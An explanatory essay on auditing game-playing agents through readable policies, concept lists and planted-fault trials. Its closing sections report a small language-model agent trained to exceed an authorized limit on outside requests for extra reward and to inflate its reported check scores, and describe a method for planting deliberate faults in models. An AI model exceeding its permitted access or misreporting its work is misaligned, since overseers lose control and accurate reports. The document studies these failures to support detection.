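|---|---|---|---|
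| C9 | Enemy 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| C11 | Agent's own state | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C2 | Enemy 1 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| C15 | Teammate 1 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| C6 | Teammate 2 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ten games are enough to show that C9 and C11 matter, but too few to tell whether a single loss is more than chance. Sun and colleagues don't report finding a shortcut this way.

The last two rows suggest, by the reasoning Grupen applied to the kitchen game, that the agents hardly coordinate, since they win without information about their teammates. That conclusion depends on the concepts being labeled correctly. To assign the labels, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each concept affected the reconstruction of each feature of the agent's view. They then matched each of 11 features to a different concept, choosing the combination with the highest total effect. An invented example with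 two concepts shows how this method can assign the wrong labels.

| Concept | Effect on "teammate" | Effect on "own state" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 1 |

The procedure labels concept A "own state" and concept B "teammate" because this gives the higher total, 8 + 7 = 15. The reverse gives 9 + 1 = 10, even though A has the largest effect on the teammate's reconstruction.

Suppose the agents coordinate using the information in A. A tester switches off B, sees the team win nine games out of ten, and concludes that the agents ignore each other. When the tester switches off A, the team loses every game, but the tester attributes this to each agent lacking information about itself. The designer might then add a reward for teamwork even though the agents already coordinate.

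The real labels are probably better than this, because Sun and colleagues' map of the effects shows clear blocks that link particular concepts to particular features. But five of the 16 concepts received no label, and those could also contain information about teammates. The labels also describe what a concept helps to reconstruct, which may differ from what the agent uses it for.

Sun and colleagues checked the label of one concept, C2, by following its activation through a whole game. The activation fell when enemy 1 moved away, recovered when the enemy came back, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. This fits the label "enemy 1", but "an enemy is close" might fit just as well. A tester could distinguish the two by swapping enemy 1 with another enemy of the same type and checking which one C2 follows.

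## What the list of concepts can and cannot reveal

Sun and colleagues had to guess what their concepts meant. A designer who writes the list by hand avoids that problem, but a readable policy can show reliance only on the concepts in its list. If two screens produce the same list of concepts, the policy treats them alike, even if they differ in other ways. In CoinRun, for example, a decision tree can head for the end wall only if the list includes that wall.

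### How OCAtari reads objects from memory

Most of the object lists in the Atari experiments come from OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which decodes the console's 128 bytes of memory. To work out what the bytes mean, the researchers had a simple vision program track objects by colour while people, trained agents and a random player played each game, then looked for bytes that changed with an object's position. They also altered individual bytes and watched what changed on the screen.

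The software has to convert some bytes into pixel coordinates. For example, Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category, and River Raid stores some positions as an anchor plus an offset. The software then lists each object's category, position, size and colour, and can add an orientation or a value such as the amount of oxygen left.

Delfosse and colleagues checked the memory reader against the vision program, counting an object as found if the two positions were within 5 pixels. The memory reader's F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections, averaged 94% over seven games. SPOC, a neural network that learns to find objects in images, scored 77%.

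The memory reader tracks objects even when they blink or pass behind others, so some of the remaining disagreements are not errors. This is further evidence that a flickering ball doesn't explain why the SCoBot followed the opponent in Pong.

The software deliberately counts something as an object only if it is small and the agent can interact with it, so it leaves out the walls in Pong and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which it treats as background.

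### A concept that the agent needs is missing

In Ms. Pac-Man, the list might show that a ghost is ten pixels to the player's left but not whether a wall separates them. The agent can partly make up for this as long as the maze stays the same, because the player's coordinates determine which ways are open. But it has to learn each corridor separately, and its tree may fill up with tests such as "player's horizontal position above 40", which make no sense to a reader without a map. If the maze changed, the list would not show it. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that SCoBots need further concepts for mazes, and suggest that other representations could incorporate path-finding methods.

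The oxygen level in Seaquest is a more serious omission, because it cannot always be inferred from the other concepts in the list. The sharks and divers can be in the same positions whether the submarine's tank is full or almost empty. A policy that has no memory and does not receive the oxygen level must treat both cases alike.

The absence of a concept from a tree is evidence about what the agent has learned only if the vocabulary contained that concept. Someone who watches the submarine run out of oxygen and finds no test for oxygen in the agent's tree might conclude that the agent has learned to value kills over survival, when it may have had no way to detect that its tank was nearly empty. OCAtari can supply the oxygen level, so a designer can avoid leaving it out of the vocabulary. But OCAtari also has a setting that removes display elements such as the score, and a designer who uses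 it should check that the oxygen bar is still in the list.

### The shortcut's cue is missing

Suppose the parcel robot's network has learned to stop at lit doors. The designers distil it into a tree, using a vocabulary that includes the number on the label, the numbers on the doors and the distance to each door, but not the lights. The fitting algorithm picks the concept that best predicts where the network stops. In the training building, the lit door is always the addressee's, so "door number matches label" predicts every stop. The tree agrees with the network on all the data and describes the rule the designers wanted, but the network still fails in a building without lights.

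The same omission protects the designers if they use the tree instead of the network, since a robot that receives no information about the lights can't follow them. But it also means they can't use the tree to check whether the network follows the lights.

Colour in Boxing is a real example, since the red boxer defeated the pixel agents but not the agents with object lists. Delfosse and colleagues removed colour from the vocabulary of their guided SCoBots in all nine games, so those agents' trees could not have revealed this weakness. The background could also be a misleading cue. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *CDE* that robots learning from images may rely on features such as background variations, but they don't measure a case of this.

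To find such cues in a pixel agent, a tester has to change things the list leaves out, such as colours and scenery, and see whether the agent's moves change.

### The concepts are there but the relation is not

A list of concepts can include the ball and the paddle but not the distance between them. This omission matters mostly for decision trees, which can't subtract one position from another as a neural network can. When Delfosse and colleagues removed all relations between objects from SCoBots, the trees did worse in six of nine games, but the neural versions did significantly worse only in Seaquest.

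Replacing a single test of the distance between ball and paddle with separate tests for each band of the court takes roughly 39 tests if the bands are 8 pixels each. The 156-pixel court then has 20 bands, and the tree needs 19 tests to separate them, plus a test of the paddle's height in each. It can still be wrong when the ball and paddle are within 4 pixels of each other.

Without relations, a reader would also have found the Pong agent's fault harder to spot. If the tree could not use the distance between the two paddles, it would have expressed the same strategy through dozens of tests of their vertical positions. The reader would see that the opponent's position mattered, but would have to combine many branches to discover that the agent was comparing it with the position of its own paddle.

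The paper's list of pruned concepts shows that the guided agents in Seaquest had no relations, yet they averaged 2,411 points, compared with 1,055 for agents with the full vocabulary. This is puzzling, because the guided agents should have scored lower if networks need relations in this game. The ablation may have started from a different vocabulary, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

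Including every possible relation takes a lot of time and memory. SCoBots with the full vocabulary took over 25 hours to train in Seaquest, compared with under 9 hours for the pruned version. Kohler and colleagues started with 172 quantities in the same game, which can form 14,706 pairs. Their software ran out of memory while fitting a tree to all the differences. Discarding quantities that never change left 54, which form 1,431 pairs.

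### A concept that carries hidden information

Even a complete list of concepts can mislead if a neural network estimates them, because each estimate can also carry other information. This leakage complicated Grupen's kitchen tests. Training rewards the network for making each estimate match its concept, but usually doesn't penalize it for including anything else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that such designs therefore don't impose a true bottleneck.

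Suppose a Pong agent has a single concept about the ball, "ball in the upper half". The network represents it as a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 means yes.

| Ball | Opponent | Network's output | Concept as a person reads it | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | Above the agent | 0.97 | Yes | Up |
| Upper half | Below the agent | 0.81 | Yes | Down |

The concept is correct both times, but the exact number also encodes the opponent's position. The action selector can use that number to follow the opponent's paddle, even though the vocabulary has no concept for the opponent. A reader who saw the numbers would probably mistake them for the network's confidence.

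To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known facts about images out of the concept list, then trained a separate network to guess those facts from the concept layer. They measured the share of the uncertainty about a fact that the layer removes, beyond what the concepts explain. The table shows the results for a standard concept bottleneck and for a version that penalizes leakage, at the strongest setting they tested.

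| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In the first two rows, the standard models predicted every concept correctly and identified almost every shape, although the concepts alone are poor predictors of shape. Most of their accuracy on shapes must have come from leaked information. Someone who used the concepts to explain the models' answers would have been wrong most of the time, and neither the concept accuracy nor the task accuracy would have revealed the mistake.

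A network can leak information that doesn't help with its task. On Shapes3D, the concept layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

The penalty pulls each estimate zⱼ towards a value that depends only on the true concept cⱼ:

penalty = γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − g(cⱼ))²

For a yes-or-no concept, g is 3 for yes and −3 for no, and γ here sets the strength of the penalty. In the Pong example, the penalty would push the two outputs towards the same value, erasing the information about the opponent. The penalty worked well on the simple images but removed little of the leakage in CIFAR-10. Rounding each estimate to yes or no before it reaches the action selector would also erase the difference between 0.97 and 0.81. The network could then pass on extra information only by getting some concepts wrong, which a tester could notice.

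These results come from image classification, so they don't establish how often game-playing agents use leaked information. SCoBots avoid the problem in these experiments because they compute their concepts with fixed formulas. For example, the vertical distance between two paddles is one height minus the other, and training can't change that formula to encode other information. The opponent's height still indicates roughly where the ball is, but this is an ordinary correlation, and readers can see when the tree uses it because the opponent appears there by name. This protection would disappear if a designer replaced the memory reader with a neural network and trained it together with the policy.

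### Lists with errors in them

A robot with a camera has no memory reader and must rely on an imperfect object detector. To imitate such a detector, Delfosse and colleagues made the software miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to their positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained on these noisy lists did about as well as those trained without the noise in every game except Kangaroo.

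The noise was fairly realistic in size. By the 5-pixel standard in the OCAtari tests, about a quarter of the noisy positions would count as wrong. Together with the missed objects, this gives an F1 score of roughly 73%, close to SPOC's average of 77%. But SPOC scored only 40% in Tennis, so a real detector could do much worse in some games. Its errors would also be systematic, such as missing the ball whenever it is near a paddle, and an agent can't average these out over several frames as it can random errors.

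The researchers ran this test only on the neural versions of SCoBots, so it doesn't show how well the trees perform. They also don't explain the result in Kangaroo. The list is rarely complete in that game because there are many objects, but that alone may not explain the result, since Seaquest has many too. Perhaps being off by a few pixels matters more when the kangaroo has to line up with a ladder.

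Noise could also encourage the shortcut in Pong. Without noise, the list gives the ball's height exactly, while the opponent's paddle gives it only to within about 4 pixels. With noise, the ball's listed height is off by about 3 pixels, and an estimate from the opponent's listed position is off by about 5. If these errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two is off by only 2.6 pixels, so an agent does better by using both. It can also use the opponent's position when the detector misses the ball. An agent trained on noisy lists might therefore depend more on the opponent, but Delfosse and colleagues don't report testing these agents in a modified game.

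### Letting an algorithm choose the concepts

The choice of concepts matters because a long list takes more work and a short one may leave out something important. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this choice with an algorithm, DRS, that picks a limited number of yes-or-no concepts from a larger bank. DRS counts a concept as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

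To measure how different two states are, they compare the values of each action. If Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, the distance between states s and s′ is

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that the concepts fail to tell apart.

One of their examples has four squares in a loop, numbered 1 to 4. The agent earns a point for each step it spends on square 1 or 3, and can stay or move to a neighbouring square. It may use only one concept. If the concept is whether the number is even, the agent can stay on odd squares and leave even ones, and its average return is 9.5. If the concept is whether the number is a multiple of three, the agent can't distinguish squares 1, 2 and 4, so it has to leave square 1 in order to leave square 2, and its average return drops to 9.1.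 With γ = 0.9, the discount that reproduces these returns, ε is 0 for the first concept and 1.9 for the second.

Raman and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that the return lost by relying on the chosen concepts is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

The bound guarantees a perfect result when ε is 0 but is very loose otherwise. For the second concept in the example, it allows a loss of up to 380, although the agent never loses more than 0.9 from any starting square. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times ε. Pong scores span only 42 points, so the bound is informative there only if ε is below about 0.002.

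They also prove that one version of DRS finds the set with the smallest possible ε if it separates the most distant pairs of states first. In the experiments, they dropped this requirement because it lowered performance in CartPole, and instead required the concepts to separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the original policy chose different actions. The tested version therefore doesn't have the second guarantee.

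DRS still performed well. Raman and colleagues used it to choose a quarter of the concepts in the bank and compared it with random choice and two simpler selection rules. When the agent received the true value of each concept, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a MiniGrid task and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When neural networks estimated the concepts from images, DRS was among the best methods in all four games tested, including Pong.

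### Would the algorithm keep a shortcut?

The bank for Pong contains 228 concepts, including some about the opponent's position and speed. Raman and colleagues don't list which ones DRS selected, and they don't test the agents against a frozen opponent. A simplified example shows how the method might treat the shortcut.

| Situation | Ball above the agent's paddle | Opponent above the agent's paddle | Best move |
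|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rally | Yes | Yes | Up |
| Normal rally | No | No | Down |
| Opponent frozen | Yes | No | Up |

If DRS may choose only one concept and sees only normal rallies, it can choose either, because each separates the two states perfectly. The third row would favour the ball, but it doesn't occur in normal Pong. Normal play does include states in which the opponent's delay matters, and these could lead DRS to choose the ball. In the actual experiment, however, DRS could choose 57 concepts, so it could include both. The opponent's position can also be legitimately relevant, because it helps an agent aim.

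DRS also depends on the original policy, which supplies its action values and preferred moves. If that policy follows the opponent's paddle, its moves change with the opponent's position, so DRS will count the opponent as relevant and would preserve the shortcut. Selecting concepts for performance in the training game gives no reason to remove a cue that works there.

It can also remove the concept that the designer cares about most. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is to the agent's right in every state, so selecting the concept "coin to the right" would not help DRS distinguish any two states. In a possible example from MiniGrid, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, but DRS selected none of the ten concepts about the horizontal positions of the key and door. That may be harmless in the training levels, but an agent with this list could struggle if someone moved the key sideways.

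A tester could use the same method to look for shortcuts. They could let DRS choose only a few concepts and check whether any are suspicious, such as the opponent's height. They could also add states from a modified game, with action values from an agent that plays that game well. The ball's height would then separate states that the opponent's height does not. As with other modified games, someone would first have to suspect that the agent relies on the opponent.

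A large ε for the entire bank would warn that a concept is missing. For example, if the bank had no concept for oxygen, two Seaquest states that differ only in oxygen would have the same concept values but very different action values. Leaving out the walls in Ms. Pac-Man would not produce a large ε if the maze never changed, because the player's position would already separate the states.

Raman and colleagues also let a simulated person correct half of the estimated concepts during play. Agents with concepts chosen by DRS still scored highest, by 87% in MiniGrid but only 4% in Pong. These corrections wouldn't fix the shortcut, because knowing the opponent's position more accurately would only help the agent follow the opponent more closely.

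### Lists written by people and by language models

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with human judgement on a set of bird photographs. Earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 concepts by hand, and DRS selected the same 112. A much simpler rule, which favours concepts that are true about as often as they are false, also selected those 112, so the match isn't good evidence that DRS captures what people consider relevant.

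People can use knowledge that isn't in the training data when they choose concepts. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of concepts for Pong because they knew the agent was supposed to play the ball, even though the opponent's position was useful in training. But people can also misjudge what an agent needs, as the drop in the Boxing agent's score suggests.

A language model can draw on similar knowledge. In Mao and colleagues' system, GPT-4 takes a description of a robot's task, such as "Open the microwave door", and lists the objects involved, in this case "microwave door handle". A second model then marks the handle's pixels in the camera image, and the robot's network learns to reproduce these marks. With them, the system outperformed the alternatives in four of five simulated tasks. The network still receives the whole image and can use anything in it, so the marks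 are not a bottleneck.

A model given the instruction "collect the coin" would presumably list the coin, even if the coin's position never varied in training. A task description is therefore a better source than training data for a list of what the agent should use. But the model would probably not list the end wall, and a decision tree restricted to the listed concepts couldn't reveal that a network was running to the wall.

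The best list of concepts for building an agent may therefore be a poor one for inspecting it, because it would leave out every cue that the agent shouldn't use. An inspector needs those cues in the list to see whether the agent uses them. The Pong fault was visible because the full vocabulary included the distance between the paddles, which a person choosing concepts for a ball game might well have left out. Without that concept, the SCoBot's policy would have had no branch that revealed the fault, and the pixel agents would still have depended on the opponent.

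## Inspection as a check before deployment

Before releasing an agent, a developer could read its policy to look for faults that don't show up in the training score. The cases so far give some idea of how well this would work, because some faults were found first by reading the policy and others by testing the agent.

| Agent | Fault | First sign | Confirmation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Shortcut: relies on the opponent's paddle | One path through a tree | Scores collapsed with the opponent hidden or frozen | Remove the opponent and retrain, or edit one line |
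| DistShift | Shortcut: follows the wall | A whole tree | Agent walked past a goal beside its route | Retrain on varied levels; one risky branch remains |
| Go agent trained by imitation | Ignores the board | The same concept number at every move | None | None |
| Seaquest | Misspecified reward: kills enemies, leaves divers | Ranking a program's inputs and watching play | Rescues in only 18.6% of cases | Add one rule |
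| Kangaroo | Probably misspecified reward: punches monkeys | Ranking a program's inputs and watching play | Agent never completed the level | Extra reward and fewer punching actions |
| Skiing | Misspecified extra reward: stops between flags | Probably watching play | None needed | Add a reward for speed |
| CoinRun | Goal misgeneralization: runs right | Moving the coin | Agent kept running through the end wall | Move the coin in some training levels |
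| Other modified Atari games | Often unclear | Changing the game | Tests rarely isolated the cue | None |
| Clean Up | Free-riding on another agent's work | Overwriting concepts | A recording of the game | None |

Reading the policy came first in the top three rows. The Go agent hardly required careful reading, so the evidence that reading helps comes mainly from Pong and DistShift.

The table can't be used to estimate how often inspection catches faults, because researchers tend to publish the faults they find, and nobody knows how many they miss. Marton also describes a tree for MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The tree accelerates the car in whichever direction it is already moving, a sensible way to build up speed. The agent may have no fault, or it may have one that nobody noticed.

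### A procedure for checking an agent

The studies of Pong and DistShift proceeded in roughly the same order. A developer could follow that order deliberately, for example if the parcel company wants to check its robot before sending it to new buildings.

1. Extract a policy. The company distils the robot's network into a tree. The vocabulary has to include cues that the robot should ignore, such as the lights above the doors, or the tree can't reveal them. This step fails if the tree uses a different cue from the network. That risk disappears if the company deploys the tree itself.
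2. Read it. The reader first lists the quantities that a correct policy would need, then checks the tree for missing and unexpected ones. Even short trees can mislead, as the overlooked lava branch in DistShift showed.
3. State a predicted failure. "The robot may struggle in new buildings" would fit almost any bad result. "The robot will stop at the first lit door, even if the number is wrong" could turn out to be false, so a successful prediction means more.
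4. Build a test that separates the two explanations. The company switches on the light at flat 12 and gives the robot a parcel for flat 15. A robot that reads the numbers stops at 15, and one that follows the lights stops at 12. A robot that is merely confused might stop at neither, and an equally unfamiliar control scene helps to identify this. The company has to test the policy it will deploy, which may be the network. This step fails if nobody can change the cue on its own.
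5. Repair the fault. If the reward is correct and the robot follows the lights, the company could prune the lights from the vocabulary or vary them in training. A better reward would be a waste of effort. A wrong diagnosis therefore leads to a wrong remedy.
6. Retest. The robot may have switched to another cue, so the company has to read the new policy as well as repeat the old test. It should also keep some buildings out of the repair process, so that the final test uses new ones.

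A reader who finds nothing at step 2 has no prediction to test. The company then has to decide, without help from the procedure, whether the policy is sound or the reader missed a flaw.

### What reading adds to testing

The main argument for reading a policy is that it suggests which tests to build. In Seaquest, Kohler and colleagues worked with 54 quantities. Altering them one at a time would take 54 tests, and altering every pair would take another 1,431. Their 32-node program uses only 12 of these quantities and compares 10 of the pairs. A tester can start with those, although the network may also depend on quantities that the program leaves out.

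Reading a policy can also reveal a failure that random tests would take a long time to find. The retrained DistShift agent walks into lava only if the lava, the goal and a wall are in a particular arrangement. If that arrangement came up in one level in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 random levels for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A reader who spots the branch of the policy that causes the failure can build such a level straight away.

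But in small games, testers may not need this help. Pong has three moving objects, so a tester who can hide, freeze, shift or recolour each one has only 12 changes to try, including freezing the opponent. In DistShift, the goal and the lava are the obvious things to move. Langosco and colleagues found the fault in CoinRun without reading the policy, by moving the only object that earned reward. Software can also search for levels that expose faults, as minimax-regret training does.

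Varied tests would probably have found the faults in Pong and DistShift too. Reading the policy probably helps more as the number of possible changes to the environment grows, but then the policy is usually harder to read. Nobody has measured when reading works better than testing.

### A perfect copy can use different cues

Another objection is that a reader of a distilled tree may be studying the wrong policy. Marton measured how much reward is lost between the policy that learned a task and the one people read, using Cohen's d:

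d = (average reward of the trained policy − average reward of the policy in use) / standard deviation

Researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large. For trees distilled from networks, d was 3.4 when the trees applied up to five tests in a row and 2.5 when they applied up to eight. For SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly, it was close to zero. In LunarLander, the networks averaged 241 points and the larger distilled trees averaged −150, so a reader of one of those trees would be studying a much worse policy than the network's.

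Such a tree's low score is at least a warning, but a tree that copies its teacher perfectly can mislead without one. Kohler and colleagues seem to provide an example, although they don't present it as one. They distilled a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize in a simulator into a tree that chose the same action as the expert every time. They describe the expert's rule as a schedule of 27 units of fertilizer after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days.

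The tree's main test subtracts the number of days since planting from a quantity called "nitrogen", which, judging by the thresholds, is the total amount of fertilizer given so far. After the first dose, the difference drops below the threshold of −17.5 on day 45 (27 − 45 = −18). After the second dose, it does so again on day 80 (62 − 80 = −18). The tree therefore reproduces the schedule even though it doesn't test the date alone.

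If a farmer added 10 extra units after the first dose, the schedule would still call for the second dose on day 45, but the tree would apparently delay it until day 55. An agricultural expert had checked which inputs most influenced the tree's decisions and found them reasonable. Neither the perfect agreement nor the expert's approval showed that the tree used the same cue as its teacher.

Large policies are also harder to inspect, and a distilled tree can have a thousand nodes. Splitting a policy by situation may help. In Tennis, Kohler and colleagues fitted one 32-node program for when the player is above the net and another for when the player is below it. Together, the two programs outscored a single 64-node program. A reader could inspect them one at a time, but not every task can be split so easily.

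### Nineteen ratings

The user study by Kohler and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people can inspect these policies. Its 19 participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate the Python program, a set of polynomial equations, a long list of numerical rules and a short list of weighted logical rules. One question was about trust, explained on the form as being able to check that the policy "selects the correct action for the correct reasons".

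Participants rated the program highest on trust, even though it takes a shortcut by testing the opponent's height. The ratings don't show whether they noticed this. A high rating could have come from someone who noticed the shortcut but found the agent's reasons easy to check, or from someone who only glanced at the program and liked its short, tidy code. The form didn't ask whether any policy relied on something it shouldn't, so the study provides no detection rate.

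The researchers could also have asked participants to mark any part of a policy that might fail against a different opponent. All four policies use the opponent's position somewhere, so the answers could have given a rough estimate of how often participants notice this reliance, but not of how often they raise false alarms.

Their other measure of readability was running speed. The programs took 79 microseconds on average to choose a move, and the networks took 466. Short programs tend to run quickly, but speed is a poor guide to whether a person would notice one suspicious condition in a program.

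Kohler and colleagues suggest repeating the study with a wider range of people and asking language models to explain the programs. They say researchers would have to check whether a model describes the program or relies on information about the game from its training. A language model that has seen many descriptions of Pong might miss a fault by reporting that the agent follows the ball, as good players do, even if this agent doesn't.

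### How many planted faults would a trial need?

A proper trial would use agents in which the organizers had planted faults. The auditors would not know which faults to look for or which agents had them. Some agents would have no planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who flagged every agent as faulty would get a perfect score.

Suppose an auditor misses each fault with probability m. The chance of finding all n faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for m:

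m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted faults, all found | Highest miss rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

An auditor who finds all of 10 planted faults might still miss about one in four faults, based on the upper 95% confidence limit for the miss rate. To bring that limit below 5%, the auditor would have to find all of 59 planted faults, or 92 of 93.

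These figures assume that each fault is a separate test of the auditor's skill. Fifty-nine Pong agents that all follow the opponent's paddle wouldn't be separate tests, because an auditor who found the shortcut in one agent would look for it in the other 58. The organizers need different faults in different games, or a new auditor for each agent. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

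The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so an auditor must inspect 59 sound agents without a false alarm to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%. But misses and false alarms have different consequences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have a fault, and an auditor catches 90% of the faulty agents but wrongly suspects 20% of the sound ones.

| | Auditor suspects a fault | Auditor passes the agent |
|---|---|---|
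| 100 faulty agents | 90 | 10 |
| 900 sound agents | 180 | 720 |

Two thirds of the suspicions are wrong, but the procedure tests each one before anyone acts on it, so the wrong ones lead to 180 unnecessary tests. The 10 faulty agents that pass are more worrying, because nobody has a reason to test them further.

A trial should also include auditors who can run as many varied tests as time allows but can't see the policy. If they find as many faults as the readers do, reading the policy adds little. This comparison needs more agents than a simple trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60%, the organizers would need about 80 faulty agents for each group. They could reduce that number by giving both groups the same agents.

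### Where the faulty agents could come from

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build models that generalize badly in planned ways. The models are language models, but the idea could apply to games.

The researchers wrote answers to multiple-choice questions for two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate both, until it answered as each character about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to 0% on B questions. The underlying questions were identical, so the model could still answer them, but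 it now responded as Alice almost every time.

The mathematics explains why. Let wᵢ be the share of answers that come from policy i, rᵢ the average reward of that policy, and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. If training changes only the shares, the push on policy i is

wᵢ (rᵢ − R̄)

If Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5 and earn 0.6 and 0 on the training questions, the average reward R̄ is 0.3. The push is +0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob, and it continues until Bob's share is almost zero. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies earn the same maximum reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead.

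That result suggests a way to plant a shortcut in Pong. Researchers could train a network to imitate two scripted players, one that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle, with 80% of the games coming from the second. The two earn almost the same reward in normal Pong, so further training should strengthen the shortcut. If following the ball earned slightly more, very long training could favour it, so the researchers would have to check the finished agent against a frozen opponent. They could make a sound agent the same way by reversing the proportions.

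The organizers of an audit of the language models would have to remove an obvious clue. The model begins its answers with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", which lets the researchers track the active policy but would also reveal it to an auditor. In a variant without names, one policy reasons in English and the other in Chinese, which is just as obvious. Without these markers, the organizers could still identify the active policy from its pattern of correct answers and refusals.

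Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, and Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect their examples to closely resemble failures that arise on their own. A high detection rate in such a trial would therefore be encouraging, but a low rate would be more informative, because an auditor who can't find a simple planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

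A developer might be able to predict a wrong goal without reading the policy. Brown and Young tried this with agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. They trained 298 agents, each with a different sequence of goals and distracting objects. They then tested every agent on 276 new pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

Their method, called latent policy gradients, simulates training with a few numbers instead of a whole network. Each feature f, such as red or ring-shaped, has a number w_f that changes during training and a fixed weight s_f for how readily the network learns to value that feature. In a simplified version, the value of an object is

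V = Σ s_f w_f

where the sum covers the object's features. Training on a goal raises the numbers for that goal's features, in proportion to their weights, until the goal's value reaches a target. If an agent reaches one of two objects, the chance that it is A and not B is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Suppose colours have a weight of 1, shapes have a weight of 2, and the target is 5. The table shows the values for an agent that trains on red crosses and then on red rings.

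| Object | Value after training on red crosses | Value after further training on red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5.8 |
| Black cross | 4 | 4 |
| Red ring | 1 | 5 |
| Black ring | 0 | 3.2 |

After the first stage, the agent should choose a black cross over a red ring about 95% of the time, because shape counts for more than colour. After the second stage, it should still choose a red cross over a red ring about 69% of the time, although that stage rewarded only the ring.

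The full method also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and it predicted the agents' choices more accurately than the simpler methods Brown and Young compared it with. A version fitted only to agents trained on a single goal also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. However, a version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well, so the method seems to capture little of the effect of order.

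Brown and Young tested whether the agents' preferences were consistent. They scored the objects from three quarters of the observed choices, then used the scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Because the scores came from watching the agents, this figure doesn't measure how accurately their training histories predict their preferences.

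Unlike reading a policy, prediction from training can be used before the agent exists. But the developer first needs the observed choices of many similar agents to fit the method, and must know which features might matter, just as the reader of a tree depends on its vocabulary. Brown and Young tested one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once, so they can't tell how much agents with the same history differ by chance. A prediction about a particular agent is a reason to test it, as a suspicious branch in a tree would be.

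Their agents could also be used to test how well an auditor can predict an agent's choices by reading a distilled policy. The outcomes of 276 choices are already known for each agent, so an auditor could distil an agent into a tree, use the tree to predict those choices and check the predictions against the record. The latent policy gradient predictions would provide a baseline for comparison.

### Language-model agents

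A short decision tree is unlikely to capture an agent that reads instructions, writes code and uses software tools. The rest of the procedure is easier to apply to such an agent, because a developer can still name a suspected fault, predict what the agent will do and build a test that distinguishes between two explanations.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, does something similar with a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs on a local machine and can also send requests to an outside service, up to an authorized limit. The software lets the agent exceed the limit but records every request. Each task of this kind meets two conditions. The agent can complete it within the rules, and some way of breaking the rules earns more than any way of following them:

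V_c < V_s

Here V_c is the best reward available within the rules and V_s the best reward available by breaking them.

After training with this conflict in a quarter of the tasks, the agent broke the rules for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts on a task involving the outside service. The instructions stated the limit, and the reward accurately measured the work done. Shen calls these violations shortcuts, but they result from a misspecified reward, as in Seaquest, and not from reliance on a cue, as in Pong. In another task, the agent had to repair software and report the results of its checks. Its reported score approached the maximum while the amount of actual repair fell.

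Shen also runs the task with a higher limit but the same jobs and reward, which works like a modified game. An agent that respects the limit should send more requests when the limit is higher, while one that ignores it should behave the same both times.

The record of requests can also support a repair. Shen subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward if the agent broke any rule during the task. The best strategy within the rules then earns more than the best violation if

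λ > V_s − V_c

If the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the penalty has to exceed 0.3. Shen used a penalty of 1. On 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence changed during the task, agents trained with the penalty completed the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for agents trained without it. Both groups completed all the work, so checking only the results would not have distinguished them.

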